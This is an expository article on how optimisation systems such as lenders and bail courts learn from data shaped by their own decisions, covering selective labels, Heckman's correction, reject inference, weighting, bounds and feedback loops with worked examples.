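# How optimisation systems select the data they learn from, and what that distorts

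## How a system comes to choose its own data

An optimisation system is software that senses its surroundings and acts on them to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called its objective, such as a bank's profit, the time people spend watching videos or the tax that an audit recovers. The provider is the company or agency that runs the system and chooses the objective. *POTs* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), a paper on tools for resisting such systems, lists as examples ride-hailing apps that set fares, navigation apps that pick routes, advertising networks that match advertisements to readers, and banks that decide on loans. According to the paper, earlier information systems stored facts about the world as if it were static. An optimisation system intervenes in the world it measures, so its decisions determine much of the data it later collects.

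Consumer lending shows the cycle. An applicant fills in a form, and the lender adds facts from a credit bureau. A model uses these facts, called features, to compute a probability of default, and a rule turns the probability into a yes or a no. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest such rule, a single cut-off for everyone. Months later the lender records whether the borrower repaid, and its engineers retrain the model on the new pairs of features and outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same cycle in courts, hospitals and welfare offices, where the prediction often goes to an official who makes the decision.

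A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. An email filter easily gets its labels from people who mark messages as spam or not spam, and the software finds the traits that go with each mark, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. A lender, by contrast, has to make a loan before it can get a label.

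### What the record leaves out

Some of the people a system affects never enter its data, because they don't use it and are not consulted. When the navigation app Waze sends drivers down a residential street, these non-users get the traffic, and Waze has no explicit way to get their feedback, as Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) observe in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. Users can also drop out of the data. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe voice assistants that understand native speakers better than others. Non-native speakers stop using the product, so its maker receives recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for everyone else. The maker may have trouble noticing, because the people for whom the product fails are no longer in its data.

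In other cases the system has a record of the person but not of the outcome. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are observed only for the cases that a decision let through. Bail is a standard example, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) cites several studies of it. A judge who detains a defendant before trial cannot learn whether that defendant would have come to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system in industry that sorts content by quality, using a model that processes images and text together. Reviewers usually label the items that the system escalates. The items it passes automatically are checked only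 by auditing a portion of them, so many never get a label.

Data can also mislead because of ignored variables, facts that matter to the outcome but that the system does not record. Data often represent "what is easy to capture", as Overdorf and colleagues put it. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that trains software to identify good employees by their punctuality. Poorer employees live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic or bad public transport. If the company records lateness but not the length of the journey, its data mislead even though they include every worker and every outcome.

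The remedy depends on what is missing. A provider that lacks data on some people has to ask them, one that lacks outcomes has to decide some cases differently, and one that lacks a variable has to start measuring it.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600. Of those borrowers, 30 default. Of the 400 applicants it refuses, 80 would have defaulted. The refused applicants include 100 people with short credit histories, only 6 of whom would have defaulted.

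| Applicants | Number | Defaults, actual or would-be | Rate | Outcome on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 30 | 5% | Yes |
| Refused, short credit history | 100 | 6 | 6% | No |
| Refused, all others | 300 | 74 | about 25% | No |
| Everyone who applied | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | In part |

The lender's records show a default rate of 5%, which is correct for the people it approved but too low for applicants in general, whose rate is 11%. Using the 5% figure for all applicants would introduce selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out.

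The lender also makes the opposite mistake. It treats the 100 people with short histories as bad risks, though they are nearly as good as its existing customers. If it had approved them too, it would have made 700 loans with 36 defaults, a rate of 5.1%. Instead, 94 people who would have repaid get no loan, and the lender's records will never show that they would have repaid. The missing outcomes therefore make the whole pool look safer than it is and this group look riskier than it is. A single adjustment to the headline rate would not fix both errors.

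These numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyses the files of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The other 5,780 applicants have no repayment record. There is also evidence that refused applicants are riskier on average. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examined whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on other kinds of credit within 24 months, and found higher default rates across products.

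The same example also illustrates the other two omissions. The 1,000 don't include people who never apply because they expect a refusal. The 100 with short histories may have paid their rent on time for years, but the form has no field for rent.

### When missing data do harm

Whether a gap in the data does damage depends on what caused it. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues apply the standard statistical classification of missing data to lending in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). Here $X$ is an applicant's recorded attributes, $y$ is whether the applicant would default, and $a$ is whether the lender observes the outcome.

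If the lender approved people by lottery, which no lender that uses a scorecard does, outcomes would be missing completely at random: $P(a \mid X, y) = P(a)$. The 600 borrowers would be a fair sample of the 1,000, and about 11% of them would default.

Outcomes are missing at random when $P(a \mid X, y) = P(a \mid X)$, that is, when approval depends only on information in the file. Despite the name, approval need not be random. For example, a lender might move its cut-off in June and record the change. Applicants with identical files would then get different answers in May and July, for a reason unrelated to whether they would repay, so the repayment records of those who got the loan can be used to estimate how the others would have repaid. A model that predicts default from the file comes out right even though its training data contain only approved applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues note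 that logistic regression, the classic method for credit scores, needs no correction in this case.

Missing data do no harm only in this narrow sense. The raw 5% is still wrong for the whole pool. Tests go wrong too, because a lender that checks its model on past borrowers is using only the applicants it already thought safest. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that the result overstates how well the model will do on all applicants.

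The harmful case is missing not at random, where approval also depends on something that is relevant to repayment but isn't in the file: $P(a \mid X, y) \neq P(a \mid X)$. For example, a loan officer meets two applicants with identical files and approves the one who seems more reliable. If the officer judges people well, borrowers will default less often than refused applicants with the same file would have, so the borrowers' repayment record will make the refused applicants look safer than they are. Kozodoi and colleagues give other examples. Staff may override the scorecard and refuse someone with a County Court Judgment (an English court's order to pay a debt) that is missing from the model's data, or a privacy rule may force the lender to drop a feature that influenced its earlier decisions.

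A real bank is harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Bücker calls the German bank's gaps nonignorable, another name for missing not at random, "by construction", because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. But declining bad risks puts a lender in the harmful class only if something outside the file influenced the decision. The bank judged its applicants on a scorecard of 13 characteristics, and if its staff had followed that scorecard exactly, the gaps would count as missing at random under the definition above. Kozodoi and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell in practice whether outside factors influenced a decision, because nobody recorded them.

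De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the standard adjustments often fail on selective labels even when the file includes every relevant variable. The lender example shows one reason. If the lender's rule refuses every applicant with a short history, no approved applicant of that kind can stand in for the 100, and any estimate of their risk is an extrapolation from people unlike them.

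### Feedback loops and exploration

After this first round of decisions, the lender's engineers retrain the model on the 600 outcomes and use it on next year's applicants. The new data contain no evidence against refusing people with short histories, so the model has no basis for approving them next time. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions shape the data from which it learns its next decisions.

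Pagan and colleagues sort such loops by the part of the process that the decision changes. They checked the scheme against 24 papers. Baumann, one of the two lead authors, reproduces it in his 2025 thesis. They also simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds one half, and in most runs group 1 starts out more interested than group 2.

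| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Rejected groups stop applying to a college | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | Interests polarised |
| Feature | The recorded attributes | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
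| Model | Which cases join the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from borrowers | Errors vanished quickly for group 1, slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The sampling loop leaves people out of the data, and the model loop leaves out outcomes. The individual, feature and outcome loops change what the data measure, and can do so without leaving gaps. None of the five loops explains ignored variables, because retraining a model doesn't add a missing field, such as rent, to a form.

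A feedback loop does not always make a bias worse. In the feature run, fresh clicks replaced bad early measurements and the bias went away. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias, depending on the type of loop. They also say there is no model loop if new cases enter the training data regardless of what the system decided, however often it is retrained. The simulations are small and use rules the researchers chose, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

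In the model run, errors for group 2 did eventually shrink because of noise. Occasionally a faulty measurement pushed someone from group 2 over the threshold, so the platform recommended the item and received a useful label. Exploration means doing this on purpose, by taking some decisions that look worse now in order to learn about cases that would otherwise go unseen.

The lender could explore by lending to 50 of its 400 refused applicants, chosen at random. It should expect about 10 defaults, compared with two or three among 50 ordinary borrowers. Only 12 or 13 of the 50 would have short histories, too few to say much about that group. If it made all 50 loans to people with short histories, it should expect 3 defaults, compared with about 12 if that group were as risky as the other refused applicants. This would be cheaper and far more informative, but someone at the lender would first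 have to suspect that applicants with short histories were worth testing.

Some lenders have made loans to people they would normally reject. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German firm that made small consumer loans. Kreditech accepted 39,579 of 59,593 applications and rejected 18,047. It also granted loans to a sample of customers without scoring them, including some its scorecard would normally have turned away. The audits in *PinSieve* serve a similar purpose, since they provide labels for items that would otherwise go unexamined.

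### Four views

Researchers disagree about how serious this distortion is and what kind of problem it is. Some treat the 400 refused applicants as a missing-data problem, which statistical methods can correct given a sound account of how the gap arose. Others argue that the refusals keep generating data that appear to justify them, so the system confirms its own errors each time it retrains. Overdorf and colleagues attribute the problem to the business, because a provider gathers the data that serve its objective and the system is meant to ignore the rest. Still others think the distortion is small because providers get plenty of information from outside their own decisions, such as the refused applicants' dealings with other lenders.

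The views differ on whether the files contain the reasons behind past decisions and include anyone comparable to the people left out. They also differ on whether the error grows, persists or fades when a system retrains on its own results, and on how much of what a system learns comes from sources other than its own choices. A further disagreement is whether a provider would look at the missing cases if it could, and who pays when it does.

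## The view that statistics can correct for the missing cases

A polling firm can estimate a whole country's opinions from a thousand interviews because it knows roughly how likely each kind of person was to take part. Researchers who treat unseen outcomes as a missing-data problem make the same argument about loans, bail and medical tests. On this view, an analyst who knows or can model how a lender chose its borrowers can estimate how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, without the lender having to lend to all of them.

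Medical statisticians worked on the problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on what medicine calls verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for a disease for only some patients, and researchers who evaluate a cheaper test on those patients alone can misjudge its accuracy.

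### Heckman's two steps

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction in 1979, in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*. In one of his examples, an economist sees what employed women earn, but not what other women would have earned if they had worked. Women with good offers are more likely to take a job, so the recorded wages may overstate what women in general could earn.

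The model has one equation for who enters the data and another for the outcome:

$$a = 1 \text{ if } W\gamma + u > 0, \qquad y = X\beta + e$$

$W$ contains the recorded facts that affect selection, and $X$ those that affect the outcome. Everything unrecorded goes into $u$ and $e$. If $u$ and $e$ are correlated, outcomes are missing not at random. Heckman assumed that the two follow a joint normal distribution. The average outcome among the people in the data is then

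$$E[y \mid X, W, a=1] = X\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(W\gamma), \qquad \lambda(c) = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $e$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $e$ (that of $u$ is set to 1), and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The last term is the selection bias. To remove it, the analyst first uses everyone, selected or not, to estimate how likely each person was to be selected, and from that computes each person's $\lambda$. The analyst then regresses the outcome on $X$ and $\lambda$ together, using only the selected cases. The coefficient on $\lambda$ absorbs the bias, and $\beta$ now applies to everyone.

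In lending, $\lambda$ measures how surprising an approval was. An applicant whose file gave her a 90% chance of approval has a $\lambda$ of about 0.2, and one with a 10% chance has a $\lambda$ of about 1.8. Someone who got a loan against such odds probably had something in her favour that isn't in the file, so her repayment record tells the lender less about other people with the same file. (Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so credit analysts need a variant that models two probabilities jointly, but the logic is the same.)

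This correction assumes a normal distribution. The assumption extends to how people outside the data would have turned out, so the recorded outcomes alone cannot confirm it. In practice the method also needs a variable in $W$ that affects approval but not repayment. If a lender moved its cut-off in June, the month of application is such a variable. Without one, $\lambda$ is close to a straight-line function of the facts already in $X$, and the correction depends entirely on the slight curve that the normal distribution gives $\lambda$.

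### How lenders fill in the refused applicants

Lenders use their own methods, called reject inference. An analyst guesses whether refused applicants would have repaid, adds those guesses to the training data and refits the credit-scoring model.

In the simplest version, the analyst fits a model to the borrowers and uses it to predict each refused applicant's probability of default. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, in which case the borrowers' records were already enough and the predictions add no information.

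Another version, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved applicants with similar scores. Suppose the lender approved 50 applicants in one band of scores and refused 50 others, and 5 of the approved applicants defaulted. The analyst assumes that the refused applicants were twice as likely to default and labels 10 of them as defaulters. The factor of two comes from the analyst's judgement. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes adjustments of this general kind as coarse.

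An analyst can also use a substitute outcome, such as a refused mortgage applicant's record on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues formally state the assumption this requires, which is that the substitute agrees with the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones with the same file. That assumption could easily fail, because a person without a mortgage has no mortgage payments to meet and may keep up with credit card payments that a mortgage borrower would have missed.

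De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in the missing label for a case when experienced decision-makers consistently agree on it, treating the agreement as a sign that the experts are right. This is reasonable where the experts have had a chance to learn from their mistakes, but it would do harm in the lender example. Every loan officer refuses applicants with short credit histories, so the method would label all 100 of these applicants as defaulters, when only 6 would have defaulted.

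Only a lender that has made loans to people it would normally refuse can check such guesses against real repayments.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse propensity weighting needs no guesses about individuals. Each observed case stands in for similar cases that nobody observed: if an applicant had a 1 in 20 chance of getting a loan, the analyst counts her 20 times. With $p_i$ as person $i$'s chance of selection, the estimated number of defaults in the whole pool is

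$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i:\,a_i = 1} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

The estimate is right on average, because person $i$ contributes $y_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to $y_i$.

Suppose the lender uses a lottery to lend to 1 in 20 of its 400 refused applicants, and 4 of these 20 people default. Each default counts 20 times, so the estimate for the refused applicants is 80 defaults, which is the true number. The 600 applicants approved in the ordinary way were certain to get a loan, so their 30 defaults count once each. The total is 110 defaults out of 1,000 applicants, or 11%, compared with 5% in the lender's own records.

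This is the strongest case for the view. The lender didn't need to assume a normal distribution or have a theory of why people default. The lottery ignored everything about the applicants, whether or not it was in their files, so unrecorded facts could not bias the estimate. But the estimate is noisy. By chance, the 20 borrowers could easily have included 2 defaulters or 6, which would have made the estimate 40 or 120. The standard error is about 35 defaults. Lending to 100 refused applicants would cut it to about 14, but the lender should then expect 20 of them to default, and someone would have to bear that loss.

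Most lenders hold no lottery, so an analyst has to estimate $p_i$ from the files, as the share of applicants with similar files who were approved. The weights then correct only for recorded facts. Errors in the estimated chances matter too, and Rambachan and colleagues limit them by combining weights with a prediction model:

$$\mu_1(X_i) + \frac{a_i}{p(X_i)}\bigl(y_i - \mu_1(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_1(X_i)$ is the default rate that a model fitted to borrowers predicts for this file. The analyst starts with a prediction for every applicant, then corrects the predictions using the weighted borrowers. The remaining bias depends on the error in $p$ multiplied by the error in $\mu_1$, so it is small if either model is good.

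None of this helps with people who had no chance of selection. Suppose the lender excludes applicants with short histories from its lottery and draws 1 in 20 from the other 300. The weighted estimate for the whole pool will be about 104 defaults whether none or all of the excluded 100 would have defaulted, and the analyst could not tell from the calculation that anything was wrong. A tiny chance of selection is nearly as bad as none, because an applicant selected with a chance of one in a thousand counts a thousand times, and her outcome alone can swing the result. Statisticians therefore require overlap, meaning that $P(a=1 \mid X)$ stays above some fixed positive number for every kind of file.

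Automated decisions often break this requirement. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off gives each applicant an approval probability of either 1 or 0. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this case and points out that an earlier method that combined weights and predictions in the same way cannot handle decisions made with thresholds. Knowing the rule is therefore not enough. The rule also has to approve some people below the cut-off, because an analyst can know a fixed cut-off perfectly and still learn nothing from it about them.

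### Strict and lenient judges

Human decision-makers are less consistent than a cut-off, and researchers can use that inconsistency. If one judge detains a defendant whom another would have released, the second judge's cases provide evidence of how such defendants behave when released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formalised the problem of selective labels in machine learning and proposed a method called contraction that relies on these differences between decision-makers.

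Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 80. An analyst can rank the lenient judge's 90 by a model's predicted risk, remove the riskiest 10, and compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to come to court with the number among the strict judge's 80. The analyst doesn't have to guess how anyone would have behaved, because the judges released all these defendants and the court recorded what they did.

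The method can only show what would happen if a model detained more people than the lenient judge did. It provides no evidence about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this approach and became the standard example of the view. The data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and needed a judge's decision on release before trial. The judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. The researchers set 203,338 cases aside for a final check, trained their model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

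Judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. The model gave the riskiest 1% a 62.6% chance of missing court, but judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. Perhaps the judges knew the risk but considered jail too harsh a way to prevent it. To test this, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, where the mix of cases didn't appear to depend on how lenient the judge was. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, 6.6 percentage points more than the next group.

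If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did, their extra detentions would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third did. The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Using the model to choose the same number of people to detain could have reduced them by 20.1%, and matching the judges' 9.9% would have required raising the detention rate by only 2.8 percentage points. Averaged over the four stricter groups, using the model would have required 48.2% as many additional detentions for the same reduction.

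One objection is that the model's accuracy may have depended on the lenient judges, who might have been unusually good at spotting bad risks that don't show up in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict the behaviour of those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been better at spotting these risks, the predicted rates would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates.

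### What judges see and the data lack

Contraction only adds detentions, but a city that wanted to jail fewer people would have to release some defendants whom its judges now detain, and nobody knows how they would behave. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. By that estimate, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, would either cut missed court dates by about 25% with the jail population unchanged, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without increasing missed court dates.

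These are the study's most quoted numbers, and they depend on the assumption that detained and released defendants with the same record behave alike. The researchers give an example of how this assumption could fail. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, know that the tattoos predict trouble and never release a young defendant who has one. The data contain no field for tattoos. An analyst who fills in the missing outcomes from released young defendants would use only those without tattoos, and would badly underestimate how much trouble would follow if the city released everyone.

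They offer several reasons to think the error is limited. Most of the 25% comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record. They also ran the calculation on the very pessimistic assumption that every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have detained would miss court. The estimated reductions were still 58% of the original figure for missed court dates and 44% for jailing.

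The researchers also tested how much the unrecorded facts helped judges. They trained a second model to predict the judge's decision from the file, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those with the highest predicted chance of release. The model had no information about demeanour, clothing or tattoos, yet it did much better than the real judges. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice seems to have made their decisions worse on average. If so, the missing facts matter less than one might fear, because judges were responding to them without learning much from them.

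That is good evidence for New York's bail courts, though all the policy results come from simulations in which judges always follow the model. Rambachan later analysed the same 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The method works only where many decision-makers see similar cases and differ in strictness. A lender with one scorecard has only one decision-maker, so it has no files from a more lenient colleague to show what the refused applicants would have done.

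Even in the courts, the judge's decision is only part of the selection. As Liu and colleagues point out, a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. Some people are in jail because a judge thought them dangerous and others because they couldn't pay bail, and a model of selection has to account for both. Lending has a similar complication, since an applicant can turn down a loan the bank offers.

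### Ranges instead of single estimates

When unrecorded facts may have influenced selection, an analyst can still work out which answers the data rule out. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, from the late 1980s on. It gives a range of possible answers, whose ends are called bounds. The lender with 1,000 applicants has 30 defaults on record and 400 missing outcomes. If none of the 400 would have defaulted, the default rate for the pool is 3%, and if all would have, it is 43%. The true rate of 11% is inside this range, but few lenders could use a range that wide.

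Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range of possible rates. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applicants with near-identical files, and chance decides who goes to whom. One approves 80 people, of whom 8 default. The other approves 60, of whom 4 default. The lenient officer's cases, with 20 outcomes missing, imply a default rate for all applicants between 8% and 28%. The strict officer's cases, with 40 missing, imply a rate between 4% and 44%. Both officers drew from the same pool, so the rate must fall within both ranges, which places it between 8% and 28%.

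Under a further condition the same data produce a single number. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, whose final version appeared in 2025, Chen, Li and Mao treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. With $Z$ as the officer, they show when this formula is correct:

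$$P(y=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a\,y,\,Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,Z \mid X)}$$

With two officers, the formula divides the extra defaults by the extra approvals. The lenient officer made 20 more loans and had 4 more defaults, which gives a rate of 20%. But those 20 borrowers are the borderline cases, whose approval depended on which officer they met. The formula assigns their default rate to everyone with the same file, including people whom both officers would approve and those whom both would refuse. Doing so is correct only if the officer's influence on approval is unrelated to the applicant's unrecorded risk. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and they derive bounds for when those conditions fail. They then train a model that can use either. Contraction has a related limitation. Rambachan and colleagues observe that it gives a single failure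 rate, although a range of rates fits the data.

Where there are no differences between officers to exploit, an analyst can narrow the range by limiting how different refused applicants could be. Rambachan and colleagues write the default rate for everyone with file $x$ as

$$\mu^*(x) = \mu_1(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

where $\mu_1(x)$ is the rate among borrowers, $\pi_0(x)$ the share refused, and $\delta(x)$ the unknown difference between the two groups. If $\delta$ is zero, outcomes are missing at random. One way to limit $\delta$ is to say that refused applicants are at most $\Gamma$ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same file. This is the multiplier from parcelling, except that the analyst now reports the results for a range of multipliers and doesn't have to pick one.

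The analyst's choice of assumption still matters a great deal, because a narrow range can miss the true rate just as a single estimate can. Suppose everyone in the lender's pool had the same file. If refused applicants are assumed to be between one and five times as risky as borrowers, the overall default rate lies between 5% and 13%, which includes the true 11%. If the analyst allows only up to twice the risk, the range is 5% to 7%, which excludes the true rate because the refused applicants were four times as risky.

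Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. They built a score to predict default within five months and measured how well it ranked applicants on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If outcomes were missing at random, the result was 0.637. If refused applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The bank could not tell from its own records whether its score was fairly useful or only a little better than chance.

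The bounds were informative for another question. The score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The researchers calculated that unrecorded differences could eliminate this gap only if they made refused applicants at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A regulator or a bank can argue about whether 1.69 is plausible, which is more useful than arguing about whether the data are biased, since everybody agrees that they are.

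### Newer methods

Papers from 2026 mostly accept that a single estimate needs strong conditions, and try to make more use of ranges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports ranges for the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when a judge may have had information that is missing from the data. It gives single estimates only when outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case had a real chance of selection.

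Valdrighi and colleagues use ranges to train a model. For accepted applicants they measure the model's error in the usual way. For each refused applicant they take a lower and an upper limit, $l(x)$ and $u(x)$, on the probability of repayment, and charge the model roughly the error it would make at whichever limit is worse. For a standard linear credit model, they prove that one round of this training ends up no further from the model they would have got with every outcome on record than

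$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\bigl[(1-a)\,(u(X)-l(X))\bigr]$$

where $R$ limits the size of the applicants' recorded features and $\gamma$ describes how sharply the error rises away from its minimum. The expectation is the share of refused applicants times the average width of their ranges. With 40% refused and no idea how any of them would repay, it is 0.4. If the lender can narrow each range to 20 percentage points, it falls to 0.08. In the researchers' lending simulations, the model trained this way did almost as well as one with access to every outcome. The limits have to come from somewhere, though. For applicants with short histories, whom the lender has never approved, its own records justify nothing narrower than 0 to 1.

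Some outcomes cannot be observed, however much anyone spends. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. The paper scores predictions against actual outcomes where these exist. For the other patients, it uses doctors' guesses about what would have happened, which it calls imperfect but clinically meaningful. This is a form of reject inference that uses clinical judgement instead of a formula.

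Lenders can pay to learn the missing outcomes, and *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines which are worth paying for. It computes the range of extreme losses, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, that fits the recorded outcomes. It then calculates how much that range would shrink if the provider revealed the outcomes of particular cases. Ranking cases by that reduction per unit of cost shows where to spend a limited budget. A lender that cared about its overall default rate could apply the same reasoning. After a lottery that left out applicants with short histories, its estimate would be 104 defaults plus anything from 0 to 100, and that whole range would come from the excluded applicants.

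## The view that the loop confirms its own errors

Heckman's correction, reject inference and bounds all start from data already collected. Researchers who worry about feedback loops think the bigger problem comes afterwards. A lender that wrongly refuses people with short credit histories never sees the repayments that would show its mistake. An analyst can improve this year's estimate, but next year's data will have the same gap unless the lender approves different people.

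The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the lender wrongly thinks a group is safe, it lends to them and too many of them default. The lender will therefore find out from its own data when it has wrongly approved a group, but not when it has wrongly rejected one.

### A shop that stops experimenting

In economics, *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studied this problem for a seller that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Each price is like a lever on a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown payouts. The seller picks from a short list of prices, updates its beliefs after each customer, and tries to maximise its total income, counting future income for less than present income. The best policy always settles on a single price eventually, but it may be the wrong one, according to the summary of Rothschild's result in *Dynamic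 Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012).

Suppose a shop knows that half its customers will buy at \$4, which brings in \$2 per customer. At \$6, either 40% would buy, for \$2.40 per customer, or only 20% would, for \$1.20. The shop thinks the two cases are equally likely and tries \$6, but the first five customers refuse. It now puts the chance that \$6 is the better price at 19% and expects only \$1.43 from the next customer at that price. Depending on how heavily it discounts future income, its best plan may be to return to \$4 for good. But even if 40% of customers would buy at \$6, there was an 8% chance that the first five would refuse. A shop that returns to \$4 after that bad luck will charge the wrong price forever, and its estimate will stay at 19% because it never tries \$6 again.

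The shop has reasoned correctly throughout. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute the incomplete learning to the opportunity cost of experimenting, since each trial at \$6 gives up a more profitable sale at \$4. A more patient shop would experiment for longer, but it would also stop after a long enough run of refusals. The strongest point in favour of the feedback view is that even a provider with flawless statistics can end up with a permanent error.

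A seller can also stop learning about demand while it is still making sales. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied the common practice of always charging the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. Their interest came from consumer credit, where a lender quotes an interest rate and the customer accepts or declines. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case. A seller who gives the second line a probability of two-thirds will charge exactly 1. The customer's decision is then equally likely under both lines, so the seller learns nothing from it and charges 1 again.

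Harrison and colleagues call 1 an uninformative price, and they show that a seller's prices can converge to it from other starting points. The seller loses 8% of its potential revenue if the first line is true and 6% if the second is. A business could easily miss a loss of that size, or decide it isn't worth fixing.

In this setting, the seller can escape the problem simply by avoiding prices close to the uninformative one. Its beliefs then converge on the truth exponentially fast, and its total expected loss stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. Tehrani and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for a seller with no starting probabilities. However, both methods assume that the seller has a list of possible demand patterns that includes the true one, which a lender lacks if it has never considered that people with short credit histories might be good customers.

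Customers may also have reasons to hide what they would pay. Loginova and Taylor model a buyer who expects to deal with the same seller again. He may refuse a high price he is willing to pay so that the seller thinks he can't afford it. The seller then often does best by charging prices that reveal nothing about the buyer.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this idea. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't becomes biased against options that look worse at first than they really are.

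Suppose many lenders try a new kind of loan that succeeds half the time, and each lender drops it for good if its first two loans fail. After two loans, a quarter of the lenders have seen two successes, half have seen one, and a quarter have seen none. Their estimates of the success rate are 100%, 50% and 0%, which average 50%, so there is no bias yet. The lenders with at least one success carry on, and their estimates all move towards 50%. The unlucky quarter stop and stay at 0%. The long-run average is

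$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 50\% + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0\% = 37.5\%$$

Every lender's records are accurate. The bias arises because the lenders that were too optimistic kept collecting data and those that were too pessimistic stopped. If the lenders pooled all their loans, the overall success rate would be about 50%, because the unlucky lenders contribute only two loans each.

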